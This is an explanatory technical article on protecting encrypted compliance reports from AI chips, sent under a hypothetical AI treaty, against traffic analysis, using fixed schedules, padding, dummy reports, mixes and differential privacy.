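# Fixed schedules, padding and batching to protect AI chip compliance reports from traffic analysis

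## Compliance reports from AI chips and what their pattern reveals

A compliance report is a signed message from an AI chip, or from a monitoring device next to it, about whether the chip's owner has kept to agreed limits. Researchers have proposed such reports as a way for rival states to check compliance with an AI treaty without opening their data centres to each other. Encryption would stop outsiders from reading the messages, but it would not hide when a message is sent, how long it is, how many others are sent with it or where they go. Those facts can reveal a lot about what the data centre is doing. Inferring secrets from them is called traffic analysis.

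A sender has four main countermeasures. It can send messages at preset times, pad every message to the same size, mix in dummy messages, or hold messages and release them in batches. Each uses extra bandwidth or adds delay. Delay matters when the parties to a treaty fear a breakout, meaning a rapid move beyond the treaty's limits that is meant to succeed before others can respond.

### Who would report, and what

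*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, uses "prover" for the party that tries to show its compliance and "verifier" for the party that examines the evidence. Under some agreements, every state would be both. For AI chips, the prover is the state or company that owns them, and the verifier is the party or body that receives the reports and judges compliance. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its domestic companies to break the rules in secret, and the verifier is a second such alliance trying to steal the prover's model weights, code and training data. If the verifier might try to steal these, the reports must contain as little information as possible.

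A security processor could produce compliance reports from beside the accelerator, the specialised chip that does the heavy arithmetic of AI. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "Guarantee Processor" that monitors the accelerator and checks its use against a set of rules. It sits inside an enclosure that shows or reacts to tampering. Such a processor could count the operations in a training run that spans many accelerators. Chipmakers could build it into the accelerator itself, but Petrie and Aarne estimate that the new chips would then take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace the old ones in frontier development. A retrofit would be quicker. A third party could plug the processor into a spare slot in the server or put it in place of the network card.

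Cankaya prefers a network tap, a simple device on the cable that connects a group of AI servers to the outside world. The tap computes hashes of the traffic, signs them, and sends only these signed hashes to the verifier, while the prover keeps the data. A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint that anyone with the original data can recompute to check that it matches, but nobody can feasibly recover the data from the hash. Later the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the prover must supply the matching data to an isolated audit environment inside its own facility. There, computers belonging to each side re-run the work and release only a verdict in an agreed format. A prover that cannot produce data matching a hash fails the challenge.

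*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adds analog sensors, such as power meters, to these two options. It also adds whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, which depend on people rather than devices.

A report's contents depend on the rule it is meant to verify. To show its location, a chip could sign replies to servers around the world, which measure how long each reply takes; Scher and Thiergart (2024) discuss this method in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. To show that nobody has altered the chip, the report could include a signed measurement of its firmware. For a limit on training, the report would need to count operations or chip-hours, and might include hashes of snapshots of the chip's memory. The simplest report is an alarm. Cankaya proposes that the verifier install sensors for suspicious radio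 or acoustic signals, which would send nothing unless they detected a violation.

### What AI chips report today

No treaty requires AI chips to report on their use, and the technology such a treaty would need is immature. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation if they adopted them today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think the vast majority of the mechanisms they survey need years of research before they can be used.

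National law is closer. The US Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for exported advanced AI chips. In early December 2026, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported that congressional leaders had approved attaching the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* adds that chipmakers would have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users.

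The act might still not require any chip to send anything. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip as alternative ways to comply. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, quotes the March 2026 committee text in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). That text counts periodic on-site audits as a security mechanism.

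Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, runs a commercial monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence that comes closer to a compliance report than any law does. According to Nvidia, the customer installs a software agent on its servers, and the agent streams power, temperature, utilisation and error data to Nvidia's cloud. Daily or on demand, the agent also collects signed measurements from the chip, and a remote service compares them with reference values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia at first presented the service as optional and said its chips contained no hardware tracking technology. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that some overseas cloud providers would have to use it for Commerce Department audits. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

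Fleet Intelligence in its current form would not be adequate for a treaty. It can show an auditor which chips a company has and where they are, but it does not test whether a training run broke a limit. The agent is also ordinary software on the operator's own machines, and Petrie and Aarne point out that an operator can easily modify or replace software.

According to Nvidia's *Configuration* page, the agent by default exports health data every minute, runs its inventory every hour and runs its attestation (the signed check of the chip) every 24 hours. The product therefore already keeps a roughly fixed schedule, though the agent also retries failed exports. Message size can still vary, because each export can include the events of the preceding minute. An eventful minute should produce a longer message than a quiet one, and the settings include no padding option.

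### What a watcher could infer

This section uses a hypothetical facility of 100,000 AI chips, about the number that Fleet Intelligence covers across all its customers. Each chip has a security processor that sends encrypted reports to a verifier abroad. The reports are event-driven, meaning the processor sends one when a job starts on its chip, when the job ends, after every 10<sup>18</sup> operations in between, and if something looks wrong. The numbers that follow are illustrative assumptions, not measurements.

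At nine on a Monday morning, a developer starts a training run on 24,000 of the chips, and within seconds 24,000 messages leave the building. A second burst of the same size follows 61 days later. Someone tapping the line cannot read the messages but can tell when the job began and ended and how many chips it used. That comes to about 35 million chip-hours. If each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations per second, the run took roughly 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A treaty might cap this figure, and a developer might well regard it as a trade secret.

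The messages between the two bursts give away more. With *n* chips at work, each doing *r* operations per second and reporting after every *q* operations, the facility sends

*n* × *r* / *q* messages per second,

which here comes to 9.6. The opening burst has already disclosed *n*, and anyone who knows the reporting rule knows *q*, so the rate gives *r*, the speed that the developer gets out of each chip. If better software raises that speed by a tenth, the message rate rises by a tenth too. If the run crashes and the engineers need three hours to restart it, the stream stops for three hours.

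A report's length also leaks information, because encryption usually changes a message's length very little. Suppose the closing report lists a 32-byte hash for each model snapshot that the chip's processor recorded. The report for a job with 200 snapshots would then be 6,400 bytes longer than the report for a job with none.

A lack of reports can also reveal information. If 72 chips stop reporting at the same moment, a rack has probably lost power or been taken out for repair. The extreme case is a line that carries only alarms, where anyone watching learns from the first message that a sensor has been triggered. Designers cannot make silence meaningless, because the verifier needs to notice when reports stop. In Cankaya's scheme, a prover who disabled a tap would also have to forge its output, or the verifier would notice the missing hashes. Similarly, Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence* release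 notes describe a signal that the agent emits at each export interval to show that it is running.

Network taps leak nothing through the length of their hashes, which are all the same size, but the number of hashes can still leak information. If each hash covers a fixed amount of traffic, the taps will send more hashes when traffic is heavier, and at a facility that serves customers this will show how demand changes through the day. Cankaya's design also addresses timing. The taps send no timestamps, because the last digits of a timestamp could be used to smuggle out information, and a gateway that the prover controls can re-send the hashes in batches or at random times.

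Real traffic would be messier than the example. Jobs overlap, chips fail, and a server might bundle several chips' reports into one message. A watcher might also learn some of the same things from other sources, such as the site's total power consumption, but event-driven reports would break the activity down by chip and by second.

### Three observers and four countermeasures

How much this matters depends on who is watching. An outside observer, such as a telecoms carrier, a competitor or the intelligence service of a state that is not party to the treaty, can see the encrypted traffic but cannot read it.

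The verifier reads the reports, but their pattern may also reveal details to it that the contents leave out, such as the exact second a job began.

The prover can also observe the traffic, because all the messages leave through its own building. It already knows what jobs it is running, but it might learn that a device has flagged it. If an alarm is sent as an extra message, the prover can detect it by counting messages, perhaps as soon as the verifier does. It can then stop the job, remove evidence or rush to finish the violation.

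The prover will object to alarms being hidden from it, because a malicious device could leak secrets through any part of a message that the prover cannot check. For this reason, the prover in Cankaya's design receives and checks a copy of everything that goes to the verifier. Even a deliberate fault leaks one bit, so Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on a tolerable rate of faults. An encrypted alarm bit could leak data in the same way, and more of it. If each of 100,000 chips sent one such bit a minute, the total would be 144 million bits a day, or 18 megabytes. That is very little compared with the weights of a large model, but more than enough for passwords and encryption keys.

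The four countermeasures work as follows in the example facility.

- **Fixed schedule:** every chip sends at times set in advance, whatever it is doing. The time between two successive measurements is the reporting interval, *T*. If *T* is one hour and each measurement goes out at once, the facility sends 2.4 million messages a day, busy or idle, and the bursts at the start and end of a job disappear.
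- **Padding:** the sender fills each message up to a standard size, so that a report with 200 hashes looks the same as a report with none. The standard size has to fit the longest report, or the sender has to split long reports across several slots.
- **Dummy reports:** the sender adds messages that hold no new information but that an outside observer cannot tell from real ones. A fixed schedule needs them whenever a chip has nothing to report.
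- **Batched release:** the sender holds reports back and sends or discloses them together. The time between two releases is the release period, *H*. Batching blurs the timing of events within *H*, but a batch of 48,000 reports is still visibly twice the size of a batch of 24,000 unless dummies make up the difference.

None of them hides the route. Under a treaty that would hardly matter, since everyone would know that the reports go to the verifier.

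| Countermeasure | Against the outside observer | Against the verifier | Against a prover looking for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | Hides starts, ends and pauses | Hides exact times within *T*, but not what the reports contain | Works if the alarm waits for the next scheduled message |
| Padding | Hides the length of a report | No effect: the verifier strips it off | Works if the alarm would otherwise lengthen the message |
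| Dummy reports | Hide the number of real reports | No effect: the verifier decrypts and discards them | Work if the prover cannot decrypt the messages |
| Batched release | Hides timing within *H*, but not the number of reports | Delays what the verifier learns; hides timing for good only if the reports omit it | Delays any sign of the alarm, and the alarm itself |

Fixed schedules, padding and dummy reports give little protection against the verifier, because it can decrypt the reports and tell which are dummies. A chip that reported its operations exactly every hour, in messages of identical size, would still give the verifier an hourly history of every job it ran. Protecting against the verifier requires disclosing less detail or disclosing it later.

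Researchers disagree about how little detail is enough. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its work, allows checks on the register, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. Totals supply much of the evidence for that argument. The example facility has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified work accounts for 70 million of them, a forbidden run of 35 million cannot fit into the remaining 2 million, though a cheat could accumulate 35 million in about a year and a half. Cankaya expects totals to fall short because they reveal little about whether a model was on an approved list or was used for a banned purpose, and asks for evidence that identifies every pass through a model. Both positions seem right for the rules they address. Coarse reports can be enough to enforce a cap on training compute if the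 devices behind the totals are trustworthy, but they are not enough to enforce a ban on particular uses. For such bans, Cankaya proposes keeping the detail inside the facility and releasing only hashes and verdicts.

Delayed disclosure works with either kind of rule. The prover can hand over a hash of its records today and the records themselves at the end of *H*. The hash prevents the prover from rewriting the records in the meantime, and the delay makes them less useful to a rival, who would learn that a large job began nine weeks ago rather than this morning. But if the records are the verifier's only evidence, a violation that starts just after one release will go undetected until the next.

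## What fixed schedules and uniform sizes can be proved to hide

Sending messages on a fixed schedule and padding them all to the same size can completely hide a data centre's workload from an outside observer. The proof takes a few lines. Building a system that meets the proof's assumptions is harder, and describing weaker protections takes more mathematics.

### The zero-leakage argument

Suppose the parties to a treaty publish a schedule that fixes when each chip reports, how long each message is and where it goes. Let *X* be the workload. Let *Y* be the trace, meaning the times, sizes and destinations that an outside observer can record. The network adds some random delay *N*, which has nothing to do with the workload. The trace then depends only on the schedule *S* and the delay:

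*Y* = *f*(*S*, *N*).

Since *X* does not appear on the right, the probability of seeing a given trace *y* is the same whatever the workload *x*:

P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) = P(*Y* = *y*).

Bayes' rule then gives the observer's belief about the workload after seeing the trace:

P(*X* = *x* | *Y* = *y*) = P(*Y* = *y* | *X* = *x*) × P(*X* = *x*) / P(*Y* = *y*) = P(*X* = *x*).

This is the belief the observer started with. Mutual information, written I(*X*;*Y*), measures in bits how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the average of log<sub>2</sub>[P(*x*, *y*) / (P(*x*) P(*y*))]. Here the fraction always equals 1, so its logarithm is 0 and the trace carries zero bits about the workload.

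With hourly reports, the example facility's trace looks the same on the Monday when the training run starts as on a day when every chip is idle. An observer with unlimited computing power could record the trace for years and learn nothing about the workload from it.

*Pacer* (Mehta, Alzayat and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that protects cloud customers from an attacker who rents a computer on the same server and infers a victim's traffic from the way it slows the attacker's own. The paper proves that the attacker learns nothing about the victim's secrets from the shape of the traffic, a property called noninterference. The proof applies to an abstract model of the system's main parts, so a programming error could still cause a leak.

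The schedule has to cover every visible feature at once. Liu, Cheng and Liu (2026), in *Structural Decomposability of Encrypted Traffic Side-Channel Leakage*, split the total leakage into three parts with a standard identity, the chain rule:

I(*X*;*Y*) = I(*X*;size) + I(*X*;direction | size) + I(*X*;timing | size, direction).

The second term is what the direction of messages adds for an observer who already knows their sizes, and the third is what timing adds for one who knows both. No term can be negative, so the total is zero only if all three are zero. Padding event-driven reports to one size makes the first term zero, but the burst of reports at the start of a job still contributes to the third.

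The direction term matters because the verifier also sends messages. If it responds to a worrying report by immediately sending a challenge, an outside observer sees an extra message going into the facility. The verifier therefore needs scheduled slots and dummy messages too.

### What the proof assumes

The choice of schedule must not depend on the workload. If a prover switched its chips to more frequent reports whenever they were training, the switch would reveal the training. Schedules can still depend on public information. Mehta and colleagues let a video service use a different schedule for each picture resolution, which reveals the resolution but not the film. For AI chips, the schedule could depend on the chip model if the treaty already made the number of each model public.

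Whether the sender misses a slot must also not depend on the workload. Suppose a chip reports every minute and misses 1% of its slots when idle but 2% when busy. Over a day, an observer would count about 14 gaps from an idle chip and 29 from a busy one, which is usually enough to tell them apart. With thousands of chips on one job, a few minutes of traffic would be enough.

One remedy is to have a separate device fill the gaps. In Pacer, the hypervisor (the software that runs a server's virtual machines) sends a dummy packet whenever a customer's machine has nothing ready to send. A gateway at an AI facility could do the same for a rack that has lost power. The verifier would still know that the rack had sent no reports, because only the chips can sign real ones.

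Gaps caused by the network are harmless only if the workload doesn't affect the network. Pacer can safely pause its schedule during congestion because the congestion depends on traffic that is either already shaped or comes from other people. An AI facility that sent its compliance reports over the same line as its customers' traffic would lack that assurance, because busy periods could slow the reports. The reports would need their own line or reserved capacity.

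Small variations in timing, or jitter, matter for the same reason. A computer scheduled to send a packet at noon sends it slightly later, by an amount that depends on what else it is doing. Mehta and colleagues measured delays with a median of tens of nanoseconds and a maximum of tens of microseconds. They estimated the longest delay, started preparing each packet that much earlier, and then waited in a tight loop until the exact moment. This slowed fast connections, so they sent packets in batches. The overhead would be negligible for a chip that reports once a minute.

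They could not rule out that contention on the server's internal connections also caused delays, although they found no clear evidence of it. They suggest having the network card itself release packets at set times. A security processor with its own memory and network connection would avoid much of the problem, because it would share less hardware with the workload.

Finally, the observer must not be able to tell real reports from dummies. This relies on encryption that is infeasible, but not impossible, to break, so the guarantee is weaker than strictly zero bits of leakage.

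Good encryption is not sufficient either, since the network may treat dummies differently. *NetShaper* (Sabzi, Vora and colleagues, 2023) uses QUIC, a widely used internet protocol with built-in padding. It could not use that padding, because the receiver does not acknowledge it and the missing acknowledgements would expose the dummies, so it sends dummy bytes as ordinary data instead. Similarly, if the sender resends only the real reports when packets are lost, an attacker who can delete packets will soon find out which ones were real.

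### When reports outnumber slots

A fixed schedule has a fixed capacity. Suppose a device sends one message a minute, with room for four records, and fills any empty space with dummies. If *B* records were waiting and *A* new ones arrive, the number left after the next message is the larger of zero and *B* + *A* − 4. A busy spell might look like this:

| Minute | New records | Records sent | Dummies sent | Still waiting |
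|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

On average 3.4 records arrive each minute, less than the capacity of four, but some still leave two minutes late. The outside observer sees seven identical messages and cannot tell that a queue formed. If the device sent an extra message in minute 3 to reduce the delay, it would reveal the busy spell.

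To avoid all delay, the device needs room for nine records a minute, the number it produces in its busiest minute. It would then send 39 dummies instead of four with the 24 real records. If the average load exceeds capacity, the queue never clears. With room for four records a minute and a steady load of five, 1,440 would be waiting after a day, and a new one would wait six hours to be sent. The device could drop records to catch up, which would keep the workload secret but leave gaps in what the verifier receives.

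This need not affect compliance reports much. A chip that reports a running total of its operations once an hour produces the same amount of data whether it is busy or idle. If a queue does form, the device can put an alarm at the front so that it leaves in the next slot. An outside observer cannot see the order of encrypted records, so the trace does not change.

### Fewer sizes instead of one

Padding every message to the longest possible length can add a lot of data, so a sender may prefer several standard sizes. *Reducing Metadata Leakage from Encrypted Files and Communication with PURBs* (Nikitin, Barman and colleagues, 2018) measures the leakage by counting the possible padded lengths. If there are *R* of them, the length of one message can reveal at most log<sub>2</sub> *R* bits, which the paper rounds up. With a single size, the length reveals log<sub>2</sub> 1 = 0 bits.

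The simplest rule with several sizes rounds each message up to a whole number of blocks, for instance of 512 bytes. Another rounds up to the next power of two, which allows far fewer sizes but can nearly double a message. Nikitin and colleagues propose a compromise called Padmé, which works like rounding to a few significant figures. For a message of *L* bytes:

1. Take *E*, the whole-number part of log<sub>2</sub> *L*.
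2. Take *S*, the whole-number part of log<sub>2</sub> *E*, plus one.
3. Round *L* up to the next multiple of 2<sup>*E* − *S*</sup>.

The example facility's closing report contains 200 snapshot hashes of 32 bytes each. If 300 bytes of fixed content bring it to 6,700 bytes, then *E* is 12 and *S* is 4, so Padmé rounds the length up to the next multiple of 2<sup>8</sup> = 256, which is 6,912 bytes. The next table compares the rules, assuming that a job can have from 0 to 1,000 snapshots.

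| Rule | Padded length (bytes) | Added to this report | Snapshot counts that give this length | Possible lengths | Leakage, rounded up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No padding | 6,700 | 0% | 200 | 1,001 | 10 bits |
| 512-byte blocks | 7,168 | 7% | 199 to 214 | 64 | 6 bits |
| Padmé | 6,912 | 3% | 199 to 206 | 103 | 7 bits |
| Next power of two | 8,192 | 22% | 119 to 246 | 7 | 3 bits |
| One size for all | 32,300 | 382% | 0 to 1,000 | 1 | 0 bits |

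Padmé does poorly here because, although it adds little padding to the report, an observer can still tell that the job had about 200 snapshots. It was designed for a much wider range of sizes. If *M* is the longest possible message, the leakage from fixed blocks grows with log *M*, while the leakage from Padmé grows only with log log *M*. Padmé never adds more than 12% to a message's length, and the worst-case percentage falls as messages get longer.

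Nikitin and colleagues tested the padding rules on collections of real files. Of 56,517 Ubuntu software packages, 83% had a size that no other package shared, and padding to 512-byte blocks hardly helped. Padmé cut the share to 3% and added 3% to the data on average. Rounding up to powers of two left no package with a unique size but added 43%.

Both kinds of size class leak information with every message, so a chip that sends thousands of reports could leak much more than 7 bits in total. Random padding does not solve this, because an observer who sees many similar messages can usually average out the randomness.

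Hashing can stop the length of a compliance report from leaking any information, and it requires sending less data than padding does. The chip can hash its list of snapshot hashes and send only the result, while the prover keeps the list in case the verifier asks for it. Every closing report is then 332 bytes long, whether the job had one snapshot or a thousand. Padmé would be more useful for the records a prover hands over later, which might range from a few kilobytes to many gigabytes.

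### Partial protection through differential privacy

Constant rates are wasteful when real messages are rare or come in bursts. Differential privacy offers a measured compromise, in which the sender lets its traffic follow events to some extent but adds enough randomness to blur each one. Take any two histories that differ by a single event, and any set *O* of possible traces. The method must satisfy

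P(trace in *O* | first history) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(trace in *O* | second history).

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection, and ε = 0 is the zero-leakage case. With ε = 0.5, e<sup>ε</sup> is about 1.65, so the trace can raise the odds that an event happened by at most a factor of 1.65. An observer who was 50% sure beforehand could end up at most 62% sure.

*DP-Sync* (Wang, Bater and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a problem close to compliance reporting. A data owner uploads encrypted records to an untrusted server, which can see when uploads arrive and how many records they contain. In one example, sensors in a building back up each event immediately. Three uploads ten seconds apart show that somebody has walked to the third floor, because only that floor has three sensors at that spacing.

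Uploading either a real record or a dummy every minute would leak nothing. To reduce the overhead, Wang and colleagues designed two strategies that both store new records in a queue.

The timer strategy uploads at fixed times, say every 30 minutes. It counts the records that have arrived since the last upload, adds random noise to the count, and sends that many. If twelve records are waiting, all of them new, and the noise is +3, it sends the twelve and three dummy records. If the noise is −4, it sends eight and keeps four for later. With ε = 0.5, the noise changes the count by an average of two records, up or down, so upload sizes still roughly follow the number of events.

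The threshold strategy uploads when roughly a set number of records has arrived, say 15. Every minute it adds noise to both the number of new records and the threshold, then compares them. If the count is higher, it uploads a noisy number of records. It divides ε between the comparison and the upload, so each needs more noise. At ε = 0.5 the noise on the count averages 16 records, more than the threshold, so the strategy often uploads early.

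Each strategy also flushes the queue now and then by sending a fixed number of records, adding dummies if necessary. Without these flushes, the timer's queue could keep growing, because the random errors accumulate. After *k* uploads, the number of records held back by noise stays below (2/ε) × √(*k* ln(1/β)) with probability at least 1 − β. For a month of half-hourly uploads (*k* = 1,440), with ε = 0.5 and β = 5%, the limit is 263 records. The threshold strategy's limit grows only with the logarithm of time.

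Wang and colleagues tested the strategies on 18,429 New York taxi trips from June 2020, which they fed in at no more than one a minute. The figures below come from their tests with ObliDB, an encrypted database. The average delay is calculated from the backlog and the arrival rate.

| Strategy | ε | Average backlog | Average delay | Dummy data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload immediately | no limit | 0 records | none | 0% |
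| Upload every minute | 0 | 0 records | none | 134% |
| Timer, 30 minutes | 0.5 | 10.7 records | 25 minutes | 5% |
| Threshold, 15 records | 0.5 | 3.0 records | 7 minutes | 12% |

(The text of the paper puts the extra data at 6% or less, but its detailed results imply almost 12% for the threshold strategy.)

The savings are large and the average delays would be tolerable for routine reports, but the worst cases are more of a problem. In queries that Wang and colleagues ran every six hours, as many as 44 records were missing under the timer strategy and eight under the threshold strategy. The flush guarantees that every record eventually arrives, but at their settings of 15 records every 2,000 minutes, the guaranteed deadline for the taxi data works out at 4.7 years. A verifier worried about a breakout would want a firm deadline for alarms, which these strategies do not offer.

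NetShaper sets a deadline and discards any data that misses it. That may be acceptable for video, but it could mean losing an important compliance report.

### How the privacy loss adds up

A single event affects only one of the timer's scheduled counts, so the timer's ε stays at 0.5 no matter how many uploads follow. Wang and colleagues can therefore keep running their system without using up the protection.

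The guarantee is weaker for related events. If *l* records come from the same source, the bound on the odds rises from e<sup>ε</sup> to e<sup>*l*ε</sup>. Wang and colleagues note that the true privacy loss may be much smaller if the observer does not know how closely the records are linked, but anyone who knows an AI treaty's reporting rules would know how closely they are linked.

The training run in the example facility starts with a burst of 24,000 messages. At ε = 0.5 per message, the bound for the whole burst is e<sup>12,000</sup>, which is no protection in practice. Noise of about two records would not hide a jump of 24,000. Protecting the whole burst at ε = 0.5 would take noise averaging 48,000 records. The run would then send about 50 million more messages as progress reports.

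Sabzi and colleagues' NetShaper handles long streams more directly. It measures the length of its queue at fixed intervals, adds noise to the measurement and sends that many bytes, so the same data can influence several measurements. The total privacy loss grows roughly with the square root of the stream's duration. A 61-day training run lasts 1,464 hours, so its privacy loss would be about 38 times that of a single hour. Longer intervals reduce the loss because they require fewer measurements, but they also delay the data.

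For training runs, a fixed hourly report is simpler than differential privacy and gives stronger protection, because it produces no burst of traffic that needs hiding. Differential privacy is better suited to rare, largely independent events, such as failures of single chips. Even there, a power cut to a rack of 72 chips would count as 72 events, raising ε from 0.5 for one event to 36 for the whole outage.

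## What dummy reports and batching can be proved to hide

A fixed schedule can hide what a data centre is doing, but anyone watching the line can still see which site sent each report, and the signature inside identifies the chip to the verifier. A prover may want to hide the sender too. If the reports show that a large training run is under way, a verifier that can trace them to one building could target it for spying or, in a crisis, for a missile strike.

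Researchers have studied how to prevent traffic analysis since the early days of email. Their methods use batching and dummy messages, and they have proved that anonymity requires a minimum amount of delay or extra traffic.

### How a mix hides the sender

In 1981 the cryptographer David Chaum proposed the mix, a relay that breaks the visible link between the messages it receives and the messages it sends. For compliance reports it would work like this:

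1. Each site encrypts its report for the verifier, encrypts the result again for the mix, and sends it to the mix.
2. The mix collects messages until it has a batch.
3. It strips the outer layer of encryption from each message, so that nothing it sends looks like anything it received. (Some later designs re-encrypt the messages instead.)
4. It shuffles the batch and forwards it to the verifier.

Chaum's mix waited for a set number of messages and put them in alphabetical order (Piotrowska, 2021, *Studying the anonymity trilemma with a discrete-event mix network simulator*). The messages must all be the same length, or an observer could match them by size. A mix's operator knows which incoming message matches which outgoing one, so Chaum chained several mixes, each with its own layer of encryption. Someone who only watches the traffic cannot follow a message through the chain unless every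 operator helps.

The rule for sending a batch determines how long reports wait and how well the batch hides them. *From a Trickle to a Flood*, by Serjantov, Dingledine and Syverson, compares several rules. To see how the main ones differ, suppose ten sites each send one report to a mix within half an hour, at minutes 1, 2, 4, 7, 8, 13, 14, 21, 26 and 29.

A threshold mix sends its batch as soon as it holds a set number of reports. With a threshold of five, it sends at minutes 8 and 29, and each report could have come from any of five sites. The report from minute 13 waits 16 minutes, and would wait forever if no more reports arrived.

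A timed mix collects reports for a fixed interval, then sends all of them. With a ten-minute interval, no report waits more than ten minutes, but the three batches contain five, two and three reports. A report that arrived alone in an interval would have no anonymity.

A pool mix always keeps some reports back. Suppose it already holds five older reports when the example begins. At minute 8 it has ten, so it sends five at random and keeps the rest. It does the same at minute 29. Each time the mix sends, every report in it has an even chance of leaving, so a report that leaves at minute 29 might have arrived moments or hours earlier.

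The possible senders are not equally likely, so Serjantov and colleagues measure the observer's uncertainty as entropy, in bits. If the mix sends *n* reports at a time and keeps *f*, and every report comes from a different site, the entropy is

(1 + *f*/*n*) × log<sub>2</sub>(*n* + *f*) − (*f*/*n*) × log<sub>2</sub> *f*.

With *n* = *f* = 5 this comes to 4.3 bits, the same uncertainty as 20 equally likely senders. The table assumes that the pattern of arrivals repeats every half hour.

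| Mix | Average delay | Longest delay | Possible senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of five | 6 minutes | 16 minutes here, no limit in general | 5 |
| Threshold of ten | 16.5 minutes | 28 minutes here, no limit in general | 10 |
| Timed, every ten minutes | 5.5 minutes | 9 minutes here, never more than 10 | 2 to 5 here, 1 at worst |
| Pool, sends five and keeps five | 21 minutes | no limit | equivalent to 20 |

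(The general formula that Serjantov and colleagues print for a pool mix's delay gives a lower figure, but their own worked example agrees with the method used here.)

A verifier that fears a breakout needs reports by a deadline, and only the timed mix guarantees that. But its batches can be nearly empty. A treaty could prevent this by requiring a known number of reports to arrive in every interval.

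### How repeated observation wears anonymity down

A mix hides one report among the others in its batch, but an observer can compare many batches. Suppose 100 sites share a mix and a random ten of them contribute to each batch. Each report carries a job number but not the site's name, so the verifier can tell which reports concern the same job. The verifier also taps the lines that run from the sites to the mix.

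When the job number first appears, any of ten sites could be responsible. The next time it appears, the responsible site is again among the ten senders, but each of the other nine candidates has only a 1 in 11 chance of being there too. On average, 0.8 wrong candidates remain after the second batch and 0.07 after the third, so three reports are usually enough to identify the site. Researchers call this an intersection attack.

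Statistical disclosure, an attack George Danezis introduced in 2003, works even when nothing links one report to the next. Mathewson and Dingledine explain in *Practical Traffic Analysis* that the attacker in the original version wants to know whom Alice writes to. The attacker compares the average batch that contains a message from Alice with the average batch that does not. Recipients who appear more often in batches with her messages are probably her contacts.

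Compliance reports all go to the same recipient, but Mathewson and Dingledine show that an attacker can sort messages by features other than the recipient, such as their language or the pseudonym they carry. For AI chips, the feature could be a type of fault. Suppose each batch contains ten reports, and 1% of reports from most sites record a certain fault. A batch without site A then contains an average of 0.10 fault reports. If batches with one report from site A average 0.20, the other nine reports account for 0.09 and site A's report for 0.11, so 11% of site A's reports record the fault, eleven times the usual share. If only one new type of chip has that fault, the attacker can infer that the prover probably keeps those chips at site A.

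The difference is small compared with the random variation between batches. The observer needs about 220 batches with site A and 220 without for the gap between the averages to exceed two standard deviations of each average. At one batch an hour, that takes about nine days with site A and nine without.

Mathewson and Dingledine simulated such attacks on more realistic networks, in which mixes held messages for varying times and senders added random dummies. Both measures slowed the attacker, sometimes enough to make the attack impractical, but the dummies did not necessarily stop it. An attacker who saw most of the traffic did almost as well as one who saw all of it. Senders were safest when they sent very rarely or almost always.

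The attack depends on the contrast between batches with and without the target. Mathewson and Dingledine note that it may fail if Alice sends the same number of messages in every round forever. A chip on a fixed schedule does this as long as it never stops. If site A loses power for six hours and the reports on one job stop for the same six hours, the verifier can link the two from that single outage. If a gateway filled the gap with dummies, the verifier could not tell from the traffic which site's reports were missing.

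### How an attacker can isolate one report

An attacker who can delay and insert messages can trace a report without waiting for patterns to emerge. With the threshold mix of five, the attacker holds the report back and sends in its own messages until the mix empties. It then releases the report along with four more of its own messages. When the mix sends out these five messages, the attacker recognises its own four, so the other is the target. With a timed mix, the attacker only has to block every other report for one interval, so that the target comes out alone.

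A pool mix makes this attack harder because it may still hold reports from earlier rounds. In one example from Serjantov and colleagues, the mix sends 100 messages at a time and keeps 60. The attacker needs five rounds and 500 of its own messages to bring the expected number of genuine messages left in the mix below one, and nine rounds to be 99% sure that none are left. A later paper, *On Blending Attacks For Mixes with Memory*, derives the full probability distribution for the number of rounds the attack takes.

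The mix can also add its own dummy to each batch, so that the attacker sees two unfamiliar messages instead of one. This would not work against the verifier, which can recognise dummies.

Senders would be easier to authenticate under a treaty than in public email. Serjantov and colleagues assume that attackers can send messages under many names, because systems for authenticating senders on an open network have proved hard to build. A treaty would start with a list of declared chips, so the mix could reject messages from anything else. That would stop outsiders from flooding the mix, but not from blocking other chips' reports.

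To prevent the blocking attack, the mix could wait to send until nearly every declared chip had reported. If it served 100,000 chips and required 99,000 reports, an attacker could block at most 1,000 without stopping the batch, so the target would still be one of at least 99,000. But a prover could then stop all reports by disconnecting 1,001 chips, so the treaty would have to treat a missing batch as a serious matter in itself.

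An attacker can also learn where a job is running by deleting reports. If the verifier expects a report on the job every hour, and one fails to arrive in the hour the attacker blocked site A, the job is probably at site A. To defeat this, each site could send several copies of its report along different routes.

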